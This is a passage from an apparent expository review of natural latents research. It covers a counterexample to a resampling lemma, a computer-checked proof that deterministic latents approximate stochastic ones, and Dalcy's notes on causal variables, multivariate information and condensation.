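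They also had a counterexample to the lemma itself, which they strengthened with Lorell's help to make the error unbounded. The following distribution shows this, where c is a tiny probability and r can be any large number as long as r times c is still tiny.

| X1 | X2 | Probability | Chance that Λ = 1 | Chance that Λ′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 1/2 | 1/2 | about 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | about 1/2 | about 2c | about 4c |
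| 1 | 0 | 10(r + 1)c | 1/(r + 1) | about 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2c | 1/2 | about 4c |

The large errors come from the third row, where Λ is almost always 0. Λ′ depends only on X2, and nearly all cases with X2 = 0 are in the first row, where the latent is a fair coin flip. Λ′ is therefore 1 in half of the third-row cases, which is (r + 1)/2 times as often as Λ was. Someone who sees only that X1 = 1 is almost certain that Λ′ is 0, so each third-row case where Λ′ is 1 adds a large error.

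As c approaches zero, the ratio of the new error to the sum of the two old ones approaches 5(r + 1)/11. When r is 20 million, a value used in checking the counterexample, the limit is about 9 million. Because the limit grows without bound as r increases, the lemma would still be false with any other constant in place of 9.

The distribution doesn't refute the result that the lemma was meant to support. Λ is a poor mediator here, with an error of about 0.69 bits, while X1 is an almost perfect deterministic latent.

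Wentworth and Lorell accepted the finding and withdrew the proof. In updates posted below the lemma, they gave a probability of over 80% that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory". They had written their 2025 paper on the assumption that restricting the theory to deterministic latents lost no generality, and they added a note that this was an open problem again. The paper's theorems are about deterministic latents and still stand.

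Nobody in the discussion addressed whether the flaw also affected the June 2024 proof that Wentworth had cited to Dalcy, but it doesn't appear to. That proof came more than a year before the lemma, resamples the observables rather than the latent, and never replaces KL divergence with a distance. The mutual-information argument above reaches the same conclusion for three observables without any approximation.

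### Partial repairs

One of the updates contains a correct result for the two redundancy conditions, found with some help from a language model. Let Q be the distribution after replacing P[Λ|X] with P[Λ|X1], and S the distribution after replacing it with P[Λ|X2]. Let R be the result of making the first replacement and then averaging so that the latent depends only on X2. Then

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

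The proof splits D(P‖R) into D(P‖S) + D(S‖R). The second part is at most D(P‖Q), because averaging two distributions in the same way can't increase the divergence between them. The failed lemma averaged the error over the resampled distribution, where cases with large errors are common. This proof avoids the counterexample by averaging over the original distribution P, where those cases are still rare.

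At the end of October, Lorell also proved a version of the lemma for another error measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. By this measure, the resampled latent's redundancy and mediation errors are each at most five times the sum of the original errors. Lorell wasn't sure whether the rest of the theory should switch to this measure.

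The original question still looked likely to have a positive answer. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen searched numerically for the worst case. For two binary observables, they found that the best deterministic latent's total error was at most about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic latent.

They noted that three deterministic latents are always available. A constant has a total error of I(X1; X2), a copy of X1 has a total error of H(X1|X2), and a copy of X2 has a total error of H(X2|X1). They hoped to show that no stochastic latent can do much better than the best of these three. A commenter gave a counterexample in which two strings of 2k random bits agree on their first k bits and are otherwise unrelated. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but each of the three deterministic latents has an error of k bits. Harwood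 and Gillen thought that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

### The computer-checked proof

Less than a year later, in *Redux*, posted on August 11, 2026, Lorell announced a proof made with AI models over about a month and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most C times the total stochastic error of any latent, with C = 1771. A commenter had written a separate formal version of the statement before the announcement, and confirmed that Lorell's proof also establishes that version.

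Contributors have since lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96. Another proof shows that it can't go below about 1.948, so there are worse cases than any that Harwood and Gillen's searches found. The smallest constant that works is still unknown. Even with 96, the bound is too loose to be informative in many examples. For the fair bit with two noisy copies, it allows an error of about 11 bits, but a constant latent has an error of only 0.86 bits. The theorem is more useful when the observables share a lot of information and the stochastic errors are a tiny fraction of it.

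The proof also gives no practical way to construct the deterministic latent, and Lorell would like a proof that does. Another contributor used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of observables, under both strong and weak redundancy, with a constant that depends on the number of observables. These results concern whether a deterministic latent exists, and don't settle whether resampling the observables produces a natural latent under weak redundancy, the case that Wentworth had told Dalcy was open.

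One commenter wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. Let X2 be a copy of a fair bit X1 that is wrong 1% of the time, and let the stochastic latent reveal X1 with probability 1% and otherwise be blank. Its redundancy errors add up to 0.0008 bits, and it mediates slightly better than a constant does. A deterministic latent that mediates as well can't be constant, and any non-constant one has redundancy errors of at least 0.08 bits, a hundred times as much. Revealing X1 less often makes this ratio arbitrarily large. Lorell's theorem avoids the problem because it bounds the total error, which here is 0.92 bits for a constant latent and 0.91 for the stochastic one.

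## What did Dalcy say about choosing and representing variables?

All of these theorems start from a fixed list of observables, and the choice can determine whether a latent meets their conditions. For example, the bias of a die approximately meets strong redundancy if the observables are blocks of 500 rolls, but not if they are single rolls. The theorems don't cover how to choose observables or how a mind stores a latent. Dalcy touched on both subjects in the February 2025 dialogue and in short notes on LessWrong, but didn't explain most of their connections to natural latents.

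### Where do the variables come from?

In 2024 Dalcy asked where the variables of a causal model come from. Total cholesterol, a standard example in the study of causality, shows the problem. It sums several kinds of cholesterol that affect heart disease differently, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount but change the risk by different amounts. Total cholesterol therefore has no single effect on heart disease.

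Theories of causal abstraction turn this into a test. One can change a detailed model and then summarize the result, or summarize the model first and then make the matching change in the coarser version. If the coarse variables are well chosen, both routes give the same answer, and any difference is an error. Dalcy proposed measuring how well a system abstracts by the error of its best high-level causal model. Mediation and redundancy don't provide this test because they concern what can be inferred about one variable from another, not the effects of changing them.

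In *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl's Theory of Time*, Dalcy discusses how far statistics alone can show which variables come first. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent, but they become dependent once we know an alarm went off, which suggests that both cause the alarm. A commenter objected that the chains A→B→C and A←B←C imply the same independencies. Dalcy replied that in some cases, certain arrows point the same way in every graph that fits the data.

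This method still needs a list of variables. Dalcy points out that factored space models, which grew out of Scott Garrabrant's work, can order any variables one defines. These models represent the world as a combination of independent factors, and one variable comes before another if the factors it depends on are a subset of the other's. If the factors are two fair coin flips, the first flip comes before the variable "the flips match". But the first flip and "the flips match" are also independent of each other. If they are the factors instead, the second flip depends on both and comes last. Using the framework therefore means choosing factors instead of variables.

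Dalcy once considered letting a neural network find the variables. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had defined the boundary of a living thing or similar system by splitting the state of the world into an interior V, an active boundary A, a passive boundary P and an environment E. Infiltration is the information that the environment gives about the system's next state beyond what the system's current state gives:

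I(V_next, A_next; E | V, A, P).

Infiltration, like the mediation error, is a conditional mutual information, and it is zero when the system's current state screens off the environment. In a note on boundaries, Dalcy suggested training a network to find the split that minimizes infiltration and the corresponding leakage outwards. The test case would be Lenia, a simulated world in which stable patterns move around.

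Dalcy later decided this wouldn't work, because the result depends on which histories of the world one considers likely. In a world with only one glider, many arbitrary splits would score well. The distribution has to include events such as bullets hitting the glider, and Dalcy thought a causal model should determine which events to include. Natural latents also depend on the distribution, as the cable example showed.

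### What do three or more variables share?

Besides total correlation, Dalcy's comment on mutual information names two other ways to extend it beyond two variables. One is co-information, which for three variables is I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|Z). The other is bound information, the joint entropy minus whatever each variable has that the others don't reveal. The values of all three quantities, in bits, for two simple cases are:

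| Quantity | Three copies of a fair bit | Two fair bits and their xor |
|---|---|---|
| Co-information | 1 | −1 |
| Total correlation | 2 | 1 |
| Bound information | 1 | 2 |

Dalcy found co-information "a bit too sensitive" because a single independent pair reduces it to 0. In fact, it can fall below 0, as the second case shows. In another note, Dalcy describes negative values as the first new phenomenon to appear with three variables.

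Bound information is the most useful of the three for natural latents. If an exact deterministic natural latent exists, even under weak redundancy, its entropy equals the bound information. In the xor case, any two of the bits determine the third, so the whole triple is a natural latent under weak redundancy, with 2 bits of entropy. No natural latent exists under strong redundancy. Each pair of bits is independent, so only a constant is a function of every bit separately, and conditioning on a constant leaves the three bits dependent.

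The same note describes what is new with four variables. Most familiar inequalities about information, including those in the proofs above, follow from the fact that conditional mutual information is never negative. For four or more variables, some true inequalities can't be derived this way. The first known example was the Zhang–Yeung inequality. With observables X1 and X2 and latents Λ and Λ′ as the four variables, it reads

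2·I(X1; X2) ≤ I(Λ; Λ′) + I(Λ; X1,X2) + 3·I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(X1; X2 | Λ′).

Dalcy doesn't apply this to natural latents, but two of its terms are mediation errors. If m and m′ are the mediation errors of Λ and Λ′, and r1 and r2 are the stochastic redundancy errors of Λ, the earlier identity for r1 + r2 turns it into

I(Λ; Λ′) ≥ I(X1; X2) − r1 − r2 − 2m − m′.

When the errors are small, the two latents must therefore share nearly as much information with each other as the observables do. This holds no matter how the latents are correlated given X, so it doesn't require resampling. The conclusion is weaker than isomorphism because each latent may still contain unrelated noise.

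### Does an agent use the latent?

Under the translation guarantee, Bob could compute Alice's latent from his own, but he may never do so. Dalcy raised a similar problem about selection theorems, which derive properties of an agent from the fact that it performs well. According to one of them, if an agent does well under many changes to its environment, an observer can reconstruct a causal model of that environment from the agent's behavior. Dalcy objected that this doesn't show that the agent uses such a model to choose its actions.

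Dalcy said the problem with these theorems is that they represent the whole agent as a single node in a graph, which leaves no internal structure to prove anything about. The related "gooder regulator" theorem splits the agent into two nodes. The first receives some data and passes a message to the second, which also receives an input specifying which of many games to play. For the agent to do well in all of them, the message must be equivalent to the probability of each possible state of the system given the data. The bottleneck between the nodes makes it possible to prove something about the agent's internal structure.

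Dalcy conjectured a more ambitious version in which the agent is a whole causal graph. If the agent performs well, this graph should contain some high-level summary of its environment that is most accurate near the agent's inputs, outputs and goals. A commenter suggested proving a result about behavior first and then adding an assumption about structure. *Dovetail's agent foundations fellowship talks & discussion*, the program for the fellowship that produced the 2025 dialogue, also lists structural selection theorems as the subject of Dalcy's talk.

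### Can a latent keep its meaning in a new context?

Daniel C began the dialogue with the example of a neuron. Its value means almost nothing to someone who doesn't know how the network computes it or what later neurons do with it. Describing the whole network would solve this, but the value would then no longer be a useful summary. Daniel C wanted parts of a world model that contain just enough information about their relations to be understood on their own.

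This matters for a word like "behind", which people can apply to things they had never heard of before. A Bayes net, a graph with arrows between dependent variables, handles this badly because it defines each variable by its connections to others already in the graph. Natural latents face a similar difficulty. One part of a model might store a temperature as a number and another as a color, so a latent that collects the shared information has to handle both formats. It should also work with parts the model hasn't learned yet.

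Dalcy took one turn in the dialogue, which didn't mention natural latents, and restated this in terms of Bayes nets and structural causal models, which give an equation for each variable. One could describe a node's relations by summarizing the equations that lead into and out of it. But these relations would be derived from the model rather than basic parts of it, which Dalcy called "kind of awkward". For example, a model of something that changes over time has to reuse the same relations at every step. Dalcy suggested a formalism in which relations are explicit variables that the rest of the model can access and that can have relations of their own. Daniel C agreed, and added that this would let natural latents move between contexts and still make sense.

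Dalcy wrote "This part sounds important, but I don't get it" about the claim that a concept should include some relational information and leave out the rest. Daniel C answered that "behind" has to include how it combines with two objects, but nothing about any particular table or cat. This example doesn't explain how to separate the two kinds of information in general. Later in the dialogue, Daniel C gave a partial rule that if several of a variable's relations contain the same information, it should be stored once, with that variable.

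Daniel C proposes storing each value x together with the function f that produced it. Suppose a neuron computes its value from two sensors that each read 0 or 1, and the result is 1. If f is "and", both sensors read 1, and if f is "or", at least one did. So the pair (f, x) picks out a set of possible inputs, while x alone does not. Pairs can also be inputs to further functions, and each pair needs to describe only its own step because the earlier pairs already describe theirs. Daniel C adds two more components, one for which other values must be computed first and one for how later parts use the result.

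All of this assumes that sensory inputs have a meaning by themselves. Alfred Harwood objected that two people can hear the same recording and understand different things if only one of them knows the language. Daniel C replied that the meaning of an input is the set of environments that could have produced it, which is the same for both listeners, and that interpreting the input correctly is a further task.

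Harwood also asked whether learning modern physics replaces a person's concepts, even though people still move chairs by intuition. Daniel C wanted a concept of a chair that contains only what many theories of chairs share, so that it survives a change of theory. Such concepts might make natural latents easier to find, since much of what an activation means in an ordinary neural network isn't in the activation itself. But the dialogue doesn't prove that these concepts would satisfy the mediation or redundancy conditions.

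### Computational mechanics

Dalcy comes closer to natural latents in a note on computational mechanics. Dalcy thought this theory was "broadly similar in directions to natural abstractions", Wentworth's wider research program on shared concepts. The theory groups all pasts of a process that lead to the same predictions about its future. Each group is a causal state, and the states and the transitions between them form an epsilon machine. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has two causal states, while a series of fair coin flips has only one.

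If the past and the future are the two observables, the causal state mediates between them exactly and is a function of the past. It is an exact natural latent only if the future determines it too. A commenter recommended three basic quantities to Dalcy: the entropy rate, or the uncertainty about the next symbol when the whole past is known; the excess entropy, or the information that the past and future share; and the statistical complexity, or the entropy of the causal state. Statistical complexity minus excess entropy is the uncertainty about the state once the future is known, so it is also the state's deterministic redundancy error.

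Dalcy was most excited by an old proposal to build epsilon machines on top of other epsilon machines. In simple cases, this turns raw data into a tree, then a Markov model, then a still more compact description. Dalcy called it "natural abstractions in its wildest dreams", but knew of almost no work on it since the original paper. The commenter suspected that constructing exact epsilon machines is computationally intractable in realistic cases, and that the higher levels would need completely different methods.

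### Condensation

No writing by Dalcy on natural latents from after February 2025 has turned up. Later that year, Sam Eisenstat published condensation, another theory of when agents share concepts. In *Condensation and relevance*, Abram Demski (2026) contrasts condensation with compression, which mixes all the information together, whereas condensation sorts the information into separate pieces so that a typical question requires only a few of them.

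In *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026), Jeremy Gillen and Daniel C worked out how the two theories are related. Condensation allows a separate latent for every group of observables. To score a model on a group, one adds up the entropies of all the latents that contribute to any member of the group, each conditioned on the latents above it, and compares the sum with the entropy of the group itself. The sum can't be smaller than the group's entropy, and in a perfect condensation the two are equal for every group.

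Suppose three observables, X1, X2 and X3, all contain a fair bit S, X1 and X2 also share a fair bit T, and each observable has one private bit. No natural latent exists under strong redundancy, because X3 contains no information about T. Under weak redundancy, the pair (S, T) is a natural latent, but it combines information shared by all three observables with information shared by only two. Condensation stores S and T separately. If it stored them together above all three observables, the score for X3 alone would be 3 bits, although X3 has only 2 bits of entropy.

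Gillen and Daniel C prove that, in general, collecting every latent that contributes to more than one observable gives an approximate natural latent under weak redundancy. Conversely, any natural latent under strong redundancy gives a simple condensation with at most twice the error.

Two agents with perfect condensations needn't agree on each piece. One could store T where the other stores "S xor T". But each piece, taken together with all the pieces above it, is a function of the other agent's version, because anyone who knows S can convert T into "S xor T" and back.

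Condensation still starts from given observables and a distribution over them, so it doesn't answer Dalcy's question about where variables come from. It also identifies each latent by the observables it contributes to, so it doesn't explain how a concept like "behind" could apply to new objects.

Having a latent for each group also raises the question of which latents matter. Robert Adragna, a later fellow in the Dovetail program, asks which of the many natural latents in a dataset an advanced AI system would learn. A collection of 20 dogs has more than a million subsets, and the dogs in any of them may have something in common.
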